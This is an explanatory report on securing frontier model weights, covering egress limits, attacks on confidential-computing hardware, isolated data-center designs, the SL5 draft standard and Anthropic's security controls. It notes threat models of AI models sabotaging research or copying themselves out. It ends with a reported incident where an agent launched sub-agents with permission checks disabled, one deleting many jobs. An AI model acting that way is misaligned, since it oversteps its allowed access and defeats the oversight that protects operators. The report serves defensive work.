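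Links between data centers are harder to restrict because they often have to be fast. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects several sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model together. If one site has a strict limit and another does not, an intruder could move the weights to the second before taking them out. If each site has its own limit, a thief with access to ten sites can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

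Administrators' connections, including the management network, need limits of their own, which can be very low because commands contain little data.

Removable media bypass all these limits. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is about 144 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. To prevent this kind of theft, Redwood Research suggests a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. An intruder could also send data out slowly by varying the timing of messages, which counting bytes would not detect.

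### Where to put the limit

An egress limit can be a software setting or a physical property of the equipment, and which of these it is determines what an intruder has to do to remove it.

| Place of the limit | What an intruder needs to remove it |
|---|---|
| Software on the model server | An administrator's account on that server |
| The server's network card | A way to change the card's settings or firmware |
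| A separate gateway | An administrator's account on the gateway |
| A link too slow to carry more | Someone in the building to replace the equipment |

A limit in the server's software gives little protection in the scenarios above, where the thief already controls the server. A limit on the network card can still work if the server's administrators can't change it, but a thief who can replace the card's firmware might remove it.

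Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security AI data centers can limit traffic at the gateway, and Anthropic is one developer that uses egress limits. A gateway keeps enforcing its limit even if an intruder controls every model server behind it, as long as all outgoing traffic must pass through the gateway. The gateway and the servers should have separate administrator accounts.

Redwood Research goes further and proposes cables that physically cannot carry data faster than a limit the developer chooses. Sending 400 gigabytes a day requires an average of only about 37 megabits per second, and a 100-megabit-per-second link can carry at most about 1.1 terabytes a day. Several independent devices could count the traffic on the cable, so an intruder would have to defeat all of them to hide a theft. Incoming data could use separate one-way links. Only the link to the outside has to be slow,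 so the connections between the model servers can stay fast.

The proposal's author, who is not a security specialist, guessed that compressing replies and limiting uploads had a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to physically break into the data center, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful defense. Even with a perfect upload limit, intruders could still run the model inside the data center for their own purposes. Redwood Research considers this less harmful than losing the weights and thinks a developer could make it hard for intruders to do this for long without being discovered.

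## Laboratory attacks on encrypted and attested hardware

An egress limit slows a thief who can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the server running them. Whether it does so is easier to test than most claims in AI security, because researchers can buy the same hardware and attack it. Several groups did so in 2025 and 2026, and many of their attacks succeeded, though the best known require physical access to the machine.

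### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. In the design, the readable weights exist only inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the hardware closes to all other software, including the operating system. The weights get there in five steps:

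1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
2. A server starts the program that will run the model. During startup, the hardware *measures* the software by computing hashes of the program, the operating system and the startup code.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains these hashes and a temporary public key, whose private half never leaves the TEE. This is the attestation.
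4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so only the TEE can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads the model.

Nvidia's recent GPUs also have a protected area. The program decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. The GPU produces its own attestation, and *C8s* (2026), a design for whole clusters, combines it with the processor's in one report.

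Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage. The design should therefore shut out the cloud company's administrators, other tenants and anyone who has stolen their accounts. An intruder who copied a virtual machine's disk, as the Brickstorm group did, would get only encrypted weights.

Encrypted and attested hardware does not shut out an intruder inside the approved program. That program has to process requests from strangers, and a flaw in how it reads them could let an attacker run code where the weights are readable. Attestation would not reveal this because its hashes describe the software as it was when it started. An intruder in the build system could also add malicious code before anyone computes the approved hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that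 produces identical output every time, so that several parties can build the program separately and compare the results.

The key service is probably the easier target. If it runs in the developer's cloud account, an intruder with a stolen administrator login can edit the rule that controls who may decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own key service elsewhere, but then has to build and secure it. Running the service inside a TEE removes the connection to an outside key service, but such a system is also hard to build. RAND's top two security levels effectively require this design.

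Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load a model, and logging every decryption. When a developer retires a flawed version of the program, it must revoke that version's permission to receive the key. Otherwise an intruder could start the old version, which would still pass attestation, and exploit its known flaw.

### What the protection costs in speed

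*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models running with confidential computing on and off, on the same server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Model on one GPU, with corrected software | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
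| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Serving with badly configured software | 30% to 40% |

The GPUs calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the lost time goes into encrypted communication. Each task that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. This made a simulated step of text generation with about 181 such tasks take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the tasks into one, the step took only 4% longer. Traffic between GPUs is also encrypted, which explains why encryption slows down training more, as well as models spread over more GPUs than they need.

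Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but their comparison is careful and they report the bad configurations too. They measured only one server, whose GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a one-terabyte model but not a two-terabyte one. They did not measure the overhead of connecting several servers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier studies that put the added delay at 10% to 20%.

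Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to run a model unprotected on this hardware. Availability may be a bigger obstacle. A newsletter post by elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs, which did not yet support confidential computing when the post appeared. An intruder who can reach both a protected and an unprotected copy of a model will take the unprotected one. Anthropic said it was "researching and building" confidential inference, so the design is not evidence that its models run this way.

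### Devices on the memory bus

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts data before sending it over the memory bus, the set of wires that connects it to main memory. In 2025, researchers attacked this encryption with *interposers*, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Memory type | Products attacked | What the attacker gains |
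|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects reads and writes | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Records encrypted traffic | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted traffic | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, other signing keys on AMD |

SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for current AI servers because it works on DDR5, the newer type of memory.

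Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. The interposer behaves harmlessly until somebody flips a switch. It then "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD had released software fixes after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, but these did not stop Battering RAM.

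Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited a weakness in the encryption itself. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically every time. An observer who cannot read the data can still see when a value repeats, and with enough repetitions can work out some secrets. Intel's older encryption for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, far less than a server needs to load a frontier model. Intel accepted this weakness in its server processors so that they could protect up to a terabyte.

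The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. A thousand dollars is the budget of the weakest attacker on RAND's scale, although few amateurs could have developed the technique. The attack also requires a modified operating system, but this is a small obstacle because confidential computing is supposed to work even when the attacker controls the operating system. According to a press report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes three minutes.

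Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate attestations from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then sign statements that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a statement from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't need to break the GPU's protection, because the applications they tested didn't check that the GPU and the processor were in the same computer.

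Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access, and that it would not list the attacks in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity mode, available on its newer Xeon processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. Servers with these processors will therefore remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

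None of these three attacks recovered a model's weights. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that did, also by observing encrypted data. But an attacker who can obtain the decryption key doesn't need to recover weights from memory.

### An attacker with its own server

A forged attestation endangers more than the machine its key came from. A state could buy a server with the right processor and extract the attestation key in its own laboratory, without time pressure. An intruder already inside a developer's network could then use the key to present an unprotected machine as a TEE running the approved program. The key service would send the decryption key to that machine, and the intruder could decrypt the stolen file. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this against an AI developer, but each step follows from what Chuang and colleagues achieved.

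This attack would work only if the key service trusts every genuine processor of the right type. The developer can instead have the service trust only a list of processors that the developer owns or rents. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or checking that a machine is in a secure data center, and Intel says owners can prove during attestation which machines are theirs. This should be easier for an AI developer, which knows where its servers are, than for a blockchain network open to anyone's computer. The list should also record which GPUs belong to which server, to stop someone from using another GPU's attestation.

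A list does not help if the interposer is in one of the developer's own servers. A bribed technician could install it, or a state could intercept the server before delivery. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include hardware tampering before installation among the risks they identify. A device that stays harmless until activated, like Battering RAM's, might well pass a test on arrival. Someone who opened the server would probably notice a hobbyist's circuit board between the memory and its slot, but a state could afford to make one that is much harder to recognize.

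For its top two security levels, RAND wants a TEE that withstands physical attack. The Intel and AMD processors in these experiments don't meet that condition on their own, and their makers don't claim they do. Newer software designs have the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting large models, excludes interposers and swapped GPUs from the attacks it considers. The developer therefore has to rely on guards, inspections and control over deliveries, or on a building designed to prevent physical attacks.

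### Attacks by software alone

An intruder who came in over the network can't install an interposer, but some newer attacks don't need one. TDXRay, a tool that runs on the host, traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine reads and writes, without showing the data itself. In *TDXRay*, its advisory on the research, AMD says the techniques are already known and outside what its own SEV-SNP product is supposed to prevent. AMD advises programmers to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

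Tracing memory accesses looks like a poor way to steal a terabyte of weights, since a model reads most of them in a similar order whatever their values. The decryption key is a better target because it is short, and carelessly written cryptographic code can reveal it through its pattern of memory accesses. A developer using TDX should therefore take particular care with the small piece of code that handles the key.

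*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper on a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. If the attack works as the paper's title indicates, someone who controls such a server could forge attestations without opening the case. Milan is several years older than the processors in the TEE.fail tests, and a developer can exclude it from the processors its key service accepts.

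A third attack starts from a program on the same GPU as the victim. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighboring ones, to let one program read and change another's GPU memory. The researchers stole cryptographic keys that stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. Copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds, which is too slow to capture such keys but fast enough for weights, because they stay in memory as long as the service runs.

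The experiment used a workstation GPU, so it is weak evidence about data center GPUs with confidential computing switched on. It is a much stronger argument against letting other customers share GPUs that hold valuable weights.

### Scrambled weights in GPU memory

The sources disagree about whether confidential computing encrypts the weights in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid, like *C8s*, say it does. Jain and colleagues say the GPU only controls access to this memory and stores the weights there unencrypted. Their account is more convincing because they cite a detailed technical study of Nvidia's system, whereas Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was there and measured its speed. The GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer, but an attacker who found another way to read the memory could get the weights directly.

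CloakLM makes such a raw copy harder to use. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order and in large, continuous blocks, which makes them easy to recognize and reassemble. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters each one across memory in two-megabyte pages, and can move the pages again while the model is running. It also sends meaningless data over the connection between processor and GPU to slow down anyone copying the memory over it.

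Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Their attacker knew the model's architecture and could check each attempted reconstruction against a correct answer from the model.

| Test | Ordinary software | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | Less than 64 megabytes |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from recorded traffic | About 90% | About 50%, no better than guessing |
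| Time to copy 48 gigabytes out of the GPU | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

The first result is easy to understand. A 64-megabyte model takes up 32 pages, and if none of them are in order, the number of possible arrangements is

$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

The attacker in the test tried arrangements of pages until one gave the right answer, which is hopeless when there are so many possible arrangements. A cleverer attacker could look for pages that fit together, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the numbers, but Jain and colleagues did not test this. They wanted reconstruction to cost as much as training a new model, but an eight-hour test can't show that it does, and a state with a complete copy could work on it for months.

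The traffic test is weaker still, since it used a simulated recording device and a small image network instead of a language model. The slower copying helps only if someone responds within minutes.

CloakLM did not measurably slow answers, but its dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. A one-terabyte model would take about 18 minutes longer to load, which may be acceptable for a server that then runs for weeks. The tests used GPUs with 46 gigabytes of memory, so the overhead on a large cluster is still uncertain.

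CloakLM's main limitation is that it requires a trusted host. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the host's operating system from their threat model, because such an attacker can read the table that records where each page went. An intruder with an administrator's account on the model server could therefore defeat it. Confidential computing protects against that intruder, so the two methods could complement each other.

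### Over the network or in the building

Much depends on whether the attacker can touch the hardware, and whose hardware it has to be.

| Finding | Intruder who came over the network | Person with access to the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Should stop an intruder who controls only the host | The makers promise little protection |
| Interposer in the developer's server | Needs an accomplice on site | Can attack the protected memory |
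| Attestation key from another server | Can use it if the key service trusts any genuine processor | Needs only a server the attacker owns |
| TDXRay | Can use it after taking over the host | Gains nothing extra |
| GPUBreach | Needs to run a program on the same GPU | Gains nothing extra |
| CloakLM | Hinders an intruder on a neighboring machine, but not on the host | Hinders someone who copies GPU memory |

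The intruders in the Brickstorm and Microsoft cases worked over the network with captured logins, forged tokens and overlooked accounts. Against groups like these, controlling who can edit the key service's rules is more urgent than defending against the laboratory attacks. Separate accounts for the key service and a list of accepted processors are also much cheaper than guarding a building. But once a developer has closed the easier routes, a state that badly wants the model has more reason to send someone to the data center or tamper with a delivery.

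## Engineering designs: isolated data centers for running models

A developer can add firewall rules, upload limits and confidential computing to an ordinary data center. It can also design a site from the start only to run a model, leaving out whatever that doesn't require so that an intruder has less to exploit. Comer and Young (2026) took the second approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They listed the steps in a generic data center and removed every unnecessary step and feature. Their design runs intermittently and tolerates delays. It has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site.

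Comer (RAND) and Young used STPA, a method that starts by listing the losses to prevent rather than known attacks. This suits defense against states, whose best methods aren't public. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside", though this comes from a design exercise, not from attacks on a working site.

### How isolation works

A network with an *air gap* has no connection to any outside network. Intruders can still get in through staff, deliveries or infected storage drives. RAND thought an air gap alone would probably not keep a top-priority state operation out of such a network at an otherwise weakly defended company.

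Isolated designs pass prompts and answers through one narrow interface, which might accept only plain text up to a fixed length. The program that checks these messages can be short enough for engineers to *formally verify*, meaning they prove mathematically that it follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The proof does not help if the specification permits something dangerous.

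A *data diode* is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A typical one has a light source on the sending side and only a light sensor on the receiving side, so no software can make the receiving side send anything back. An intruder can't run a remote desktop session through a diode because the session needs traffic both ways.

But a diode doesn't inspect what it carries, and a service that takes prompts and returns answers needs one diode for each direction. An intruder who had taken over the machines inside could receive commands through the incoming diode and send data out through the outgoing one. The design's security therefore depends on the checking programs as much as on the diodes. The diodes keep the two checks separate, so someone who takes over the outgoing checker can't send commands in through the outgoing connection.

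### From a prompt to an answer

RAND published its design for a *secure inference data center* in August 2026. The design combines strict partitions, data diodes and formally verified rules for passing data between partitions, and is meant to reach SL5. It protects prompts and answers as well as weights.

The following example, which is not RAND's specification, shows how parts of this kind might work together to handle a request to such a site.

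1. The prompt arrives in an outer partition, which holds no weights. A program there converts it to plain text in a fixed format.
2. The text passes through a diode to a checker, which rejects anything that doesn't fit the format.
3. The model, running on software that nobody can change from outside, writes an answer.
4. A second checker enforces the format and maximum length of the answer, which then passes through an outgoing diode.
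5. The outer partition sends the answer to the user.

An intruder could still take over the outer partition, as the Brickstorm group took over edge appliances, and read or alter the messages there unless something else protects them. Moving beyond that partition would be much harder. The table compares the features of an isolated site with steps from known intrusions, and its verdicts are inferences.

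| Feature | Step it would remove | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| No remote administration | Brickstorm's login to vCenter with a captured password | Recruiting an administrator who works inside |
| No reliance on outside login systems | Storm-0558's use of forged tokens | Stealing credentials issued inside |
| Incoming diode and fixed format | The remote desktop session that crossed from the DMZ in CISA's case | A malicious prompt in the correct format |
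| Fixed software | Automatic download of a tampered library | A backdoor in the approved version |
| Outgoing diode and checker | Bulk copying of the weights over the network | Hiding data in answers |
| Restricted physical access | Installing an interposer or carrying out a memory card | Bribing someone with permission to enter |

Data hidden in answers is less of a problem at a site with few users. Suppose an emergency agency receives 10,000 answers a day of about 6,000 bytes each, or 60 megabytes in total. Even a thief who could use all of that traffic would need

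$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bytes per day}} \approx 16{,}700\ \text{days}$$

to send out a one-terabyte model, or about 46 years. With 14-fold compression, the theft would still take more than three years. A public chatbot sends far too much text for such a low limit.

Counting bytes misses data hidden in the timing of messages or in their technical headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes these hidden channels. It also proposes taps on every data cable leaving the cluster, which would record hashes of all traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. This system is designed to reveal undeclared computing work, but a developer could use a similar record to investigate a suspected theft.

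RAND claims that proven technology is enough, but it also recommends that developers begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim applies to the parts and not yet to a finished site. Reviewers can search a design for missing defenses and prove properties of its checking programs, but they can't tell from the design whether technicians will prop a door open or whether the installed equipment will match the drawings. A red team would have to test this by attacking a prototype, preferably with people both inside and outside the building.

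### What common standards leave out

A developer that wants an auditor to confirm its security will usually choose an established standard. The Foundation for American Innovation compared several, including NIST's catalogs, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, which do not include AI training.

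The standards focus on data entering and leaving a data center, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between its own machines, at speeds that can make inspection impractical. The standards also have gaps around the management plane and, except at classified sites, rarely require much protection against *emanations*, the radio signals and other traces that equipment gives off.

These gaps are harder to close partly because only a few companies supply the main AI hardware, which leaves a data center little leverage to demand better firmware. Operators also have a reason to delay investigating alerts, since shutting down a cluster to do so wastes expensive computing time.

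The comparison covers sites with a single owner and no other tenants, and leaves out inference. Its points about the management plane, suppliers and emanations also apply to serving systems, which use much of the same equipment. The comparison identifies questions an auditor might fail to ask, but it doesn't prove that developers have neglected those issues.

Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an *overlay*, a document that adapts general controls to a particular use. It also suggests treating the management plane as the most sensitive tier of the network and preparing response plans specifically for weight theft.

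### The SL5 Task Force's overlay

A month later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft overlay for defending against the strongest attackers. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. In July, a NIST (2026) workshop on AI data center security included talks on this overlay and on a RAND standard for SL3.

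The overlay builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls with blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control requires an organization to use diverse technologies for components of its choice. The overlay fills in that blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and requires at least two from different suppliers on each connection. Organizations that already use the catalog can therefore see what SL5 would add.

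The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Later versions will add the controls already common at classified sites, so a developer that implemented the whole draft would still not reach SL5.

The draft mainly addresses OC5, RAND's strongest class of attack. Unlike RAND's 2024 study, it covers sabotage and outages as well as theft. It also covers AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the data center. Many of the same defenses should work against these models, but this version adds none specifically for them.

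Thiergart and colleagues have a different use in mind from RAND's secure inference data center. They expect SL5 to matter most to a lab close to automating AI research, which would get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Their design therefore has to accommodate researchers and training, and it has two layers:

- The *SL5 Network* has no connection to outside networks but may cover several sites, including offices. AI models can run research experiments here in confined environments.
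- *Weight Enclaves* inside that network contain the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. They run only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write code interactively in them.

Hardware caps the data leaving each Weight Enclave. As in earlier proposals for upload limits, this works only if the model is much larger than its useful output. A developer can reduce the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by having it send out only a high-level plan for a weaker model outside to carry out. The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap, so nobody can yet calculate how long a theft would take.

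### Chips, buildings and staff

The draft's hardware requirements go beyond what developers can currently buy. It calls for accelerators that stop the server around them from reading their memory, whatever software that server runs. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's processor for part of this protection. The laboratory attacks of 2025 showed that anyone with physical access could break this kind of protection on Intel and AMD processors. The draft also requires protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the accelerator's computing cores.

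An accelerator that runs only approved operations might still leak the weights, because a compromised server could request harmless operations in an order that gradually copies them into the output. To prevent this, the accelerator could check the order, or the developer could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify those. The Task Force considers both methods promising but doesn't know whether they will work for training and other ordinary tasks.

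The systems are in *Red Zones*, rooms built to the US intelligence agencies' rules for handling secrets. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and their entrances have two interlocking doors to stop anyone from following an authorized person in. Racks that process protected models need an additional 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

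| Area | Main requirement | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two people with the highest internal clearance present at all times | Whether a private company can vet people well enough |
| Incoming data | Isolation and screening before use | Whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content |
| Enclaves | Separation from the rest of the network | Whether this takes a separate rack, room or building |
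| Certification | The company's own security chief approves the site | Whether self-certification provides enough assurance |

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, where staff also face restrictions after they leave. Private companies can't access as much information about people as a government can, so the Task Force thinks they may need government help. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely companies can monitor staff. These limits matter because isolation removes many remote routes of attack, which makes recruiting an insider more attractive.

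Screening incoming data is a particularly weak point. The draft requires developers to keep outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but says that the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Poisoned training data that has been approved can do harm even without a network connection.

### Links between sites

Traffic between the sites of an SL5 Network passes through two encryption devices in series. The devices come from different manufacturers, so if one has a flaw, the other should still protect the data. Any Weight Enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if it is encrypted.

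The Task Force still doesn't know whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. Each Weight Enclave must fit within a single facility, and enclaves can't connect directly over a network. Transfers above the outgoing limit have to travel on encrypted storage devices under physical guard.

This could rule out training one model across several sites. During training, sites exchange updates that normally contain about one number per model parameter. An uncompressed update is therefore roughly as large as the weights, so a link that can carry one update a day can also carry out all the weights in the same time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work if couriers delivered updates daily, but they call the idea speculative.

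### The NSA's warning about encryption

On December 2, 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. But the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

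Officials have not disclosed which methods the discoveries affect. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* says their significance is unclear and cites an official who said they differ from a theoretical result Anthropic had published that week. The warning is therefore a reason to check which encryption a design uses and to make that encryption replaceable, but it isn't evidence that anyone can read a well-encrypted link today.

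Two encryption devices on the same link might fail together if both use the same flawed mathematical method. Using different suppliers protects against one company's mistakes but not against this shared flaw, so a developer could ask for different methods as well as different suppliers.

Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Old weights probably lose value faster than diplomatic secrets, because newer models overtake them. The SL5 design also keeps bulk copies of the weights off its links, so a recording would more likely expose research results than weights, unless a spy also copied one of the encrypted storage devices.

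A weakness in digital signatures could do more damage, because both signed software and attestation depend on them. An attacker who could forge signatures might get unapproved code accepted as genuine. In the draft, accelerators check their firmware with keys that the manufacturer builds into the chip, and those keys could be difficult to replace.

Data diodes and physical limits on bandwidth don't use encryption, so they would keep working. The NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, which is easier at a site with few connections.

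### The price of isolation

The restrictions that protect RAND's design also limit its uses. A model at such a site can't search the live internet or call an outside program while answering. Updates, including security fixes, are slow because every change needs new checks before it is installed. However, an attacker has fewer ways to reach an unpatched flaw.

Under the SL5 draft, researchers could work from an office far from the data center, but not from home, because every access point must be in a Red Zone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting a lab's research ideas could also involve limits on remote work, travel and communication. A lab that competes for researchers might lose some over such rules.

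Supply is another constraint. Accelerator makers have to include security features before they finalize a chip's design, so a developer can't order them shortly before opening a site. The guarded interfaces that armed forces use between networks with different classification levels generally can't be bought off the shelf either. According to Perrigo, the Harris brothers warned in a 2025 report that China makes most generators, transformers and other critical data center components, and could delay deliveries.

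### Whether to build now

The Task Force wants frontier infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with labs able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months isn't enough to build a shielded building or design a chip, so labs have to finish that work before they know whether they will need SL5. RAND estimated in 2024 that the necessary measures might take five years, which gives about the same date.

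OpenAI expects automated AI researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI research will probably be automated before SL5 is achieved. Companies are building data centers that IAPS considers inadequate against advanced states. Shielding and separate rooms are much easier to include while a building is still being designed.

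A developer that builds early could spend a great deal on the wrong design. The draft does not settle the bandwidth cap, the shielding or the degree of physical separation, and these decisions could change the building. RAND recommends its own design only for a few uses, where people may accept delays and few features in return for protection. The Task Force's wider ambition depends on its expectation that labs will earn more from internal research than from customers. A lab that still depends on income from its public service would get much less from a site that customers can't reach.

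Pilot projects are a sensible response to this uncertainty because red teams could attack them and they are small enough to replace if the design proves wrong. Meanwhile, developers can fund preparations that are useful under almost any design, such as asking chip makers for better memory isolation and reserving space for a separate enclave.

An isolated site protects a model only if the developer doesn't keep the same weights somewhere easier to enter. If the public service also runs the model, an intruder can target that copy instead of getting past the diodes and shielded racks. Isolation is therefore most useful for unreleased models, and much less useful once the lab serves the model from an ordinary data center.

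## Developers' own reports and outside ratings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two scales are separate. Anthropic chooses an ASL by how much a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, whereas RAND's levels describe which attacks a developer can withstand. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the protections as a precaution, because it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. The aim was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

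Anthropic gives less protection to models it considers less dangerous. According to its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the company still kept Sonnet 4 under the less extensive ASL-2 protections.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 and highlights four: approval by a second person for access to the weights, limits on outgoing data, a list of permitted programs, and stricter review of code changes. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls that protect the weights, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted in late August, describes several more changes that the company began in April.

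| Area | May 2025 | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | A second person approves each request, for a limited time | The same rule, and fewer accounts with standing access |
| Outgoing data | Preliminary egress limits | Egress limits, and clusters that block outbound traffic by default |
| Permitted software | A list of approved programs on company devices | Still among the ten controls |
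| Privileged logins | Hardware security keys and automatic timeouts | A new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts, and privileged operations only from approved network locations |
| Monitoring | Central logs, automatic alerts and decoys | More detailed monitoring of individual machines |

The rule about network locations suits the intrusions in the case reports. In CISA's seventeen-month case, the intruder used an outside IT provider's account to log in to vCenter from a domain controller. A company that accepted such logins only from the provider's usual location would have refused this one, despite the correct password. Requiring a new login every hour probably helps less, because an intruder who controls an administrator's computer can wait for the next one.

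Anthropic describes the list of permitted programs as a way to block less sophisticated malware. Such a list blocks little of what groups like Salt Typhoon do, because they mostly use a device's built-in functions.

In 2025 Anthropic expected its egress limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. It hasn't published the figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped its security team detect intrusions. It considers the limits a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

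In 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Before then, some accounts presumably did not need a fresh approval for each use. The company said that by early April its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting set criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

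It is hard to judge the ten controls from outside because Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them without revealing which six. Publishing them could help an attacker, so the redaction is reasonable. But only four of the ten are free of hidden caveats. If the caveats were spread at random, the chance that approval by two people, the egress limits and the list of permitted programs all escaped would be

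$$\frac{\binom{7}{6}}{\binom{10}{6}} = \frac{7}{210} = \frac{1}{30}$$

At least one of the three therefore very probably has an exception that the public doesn't know about. This is unsurprising, since in 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work.

One incident in the August report, as ai.rud.is relays it, shows how monitoring can fail on an important system. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone, but an intruder who copied a weight file would leave no such sign.

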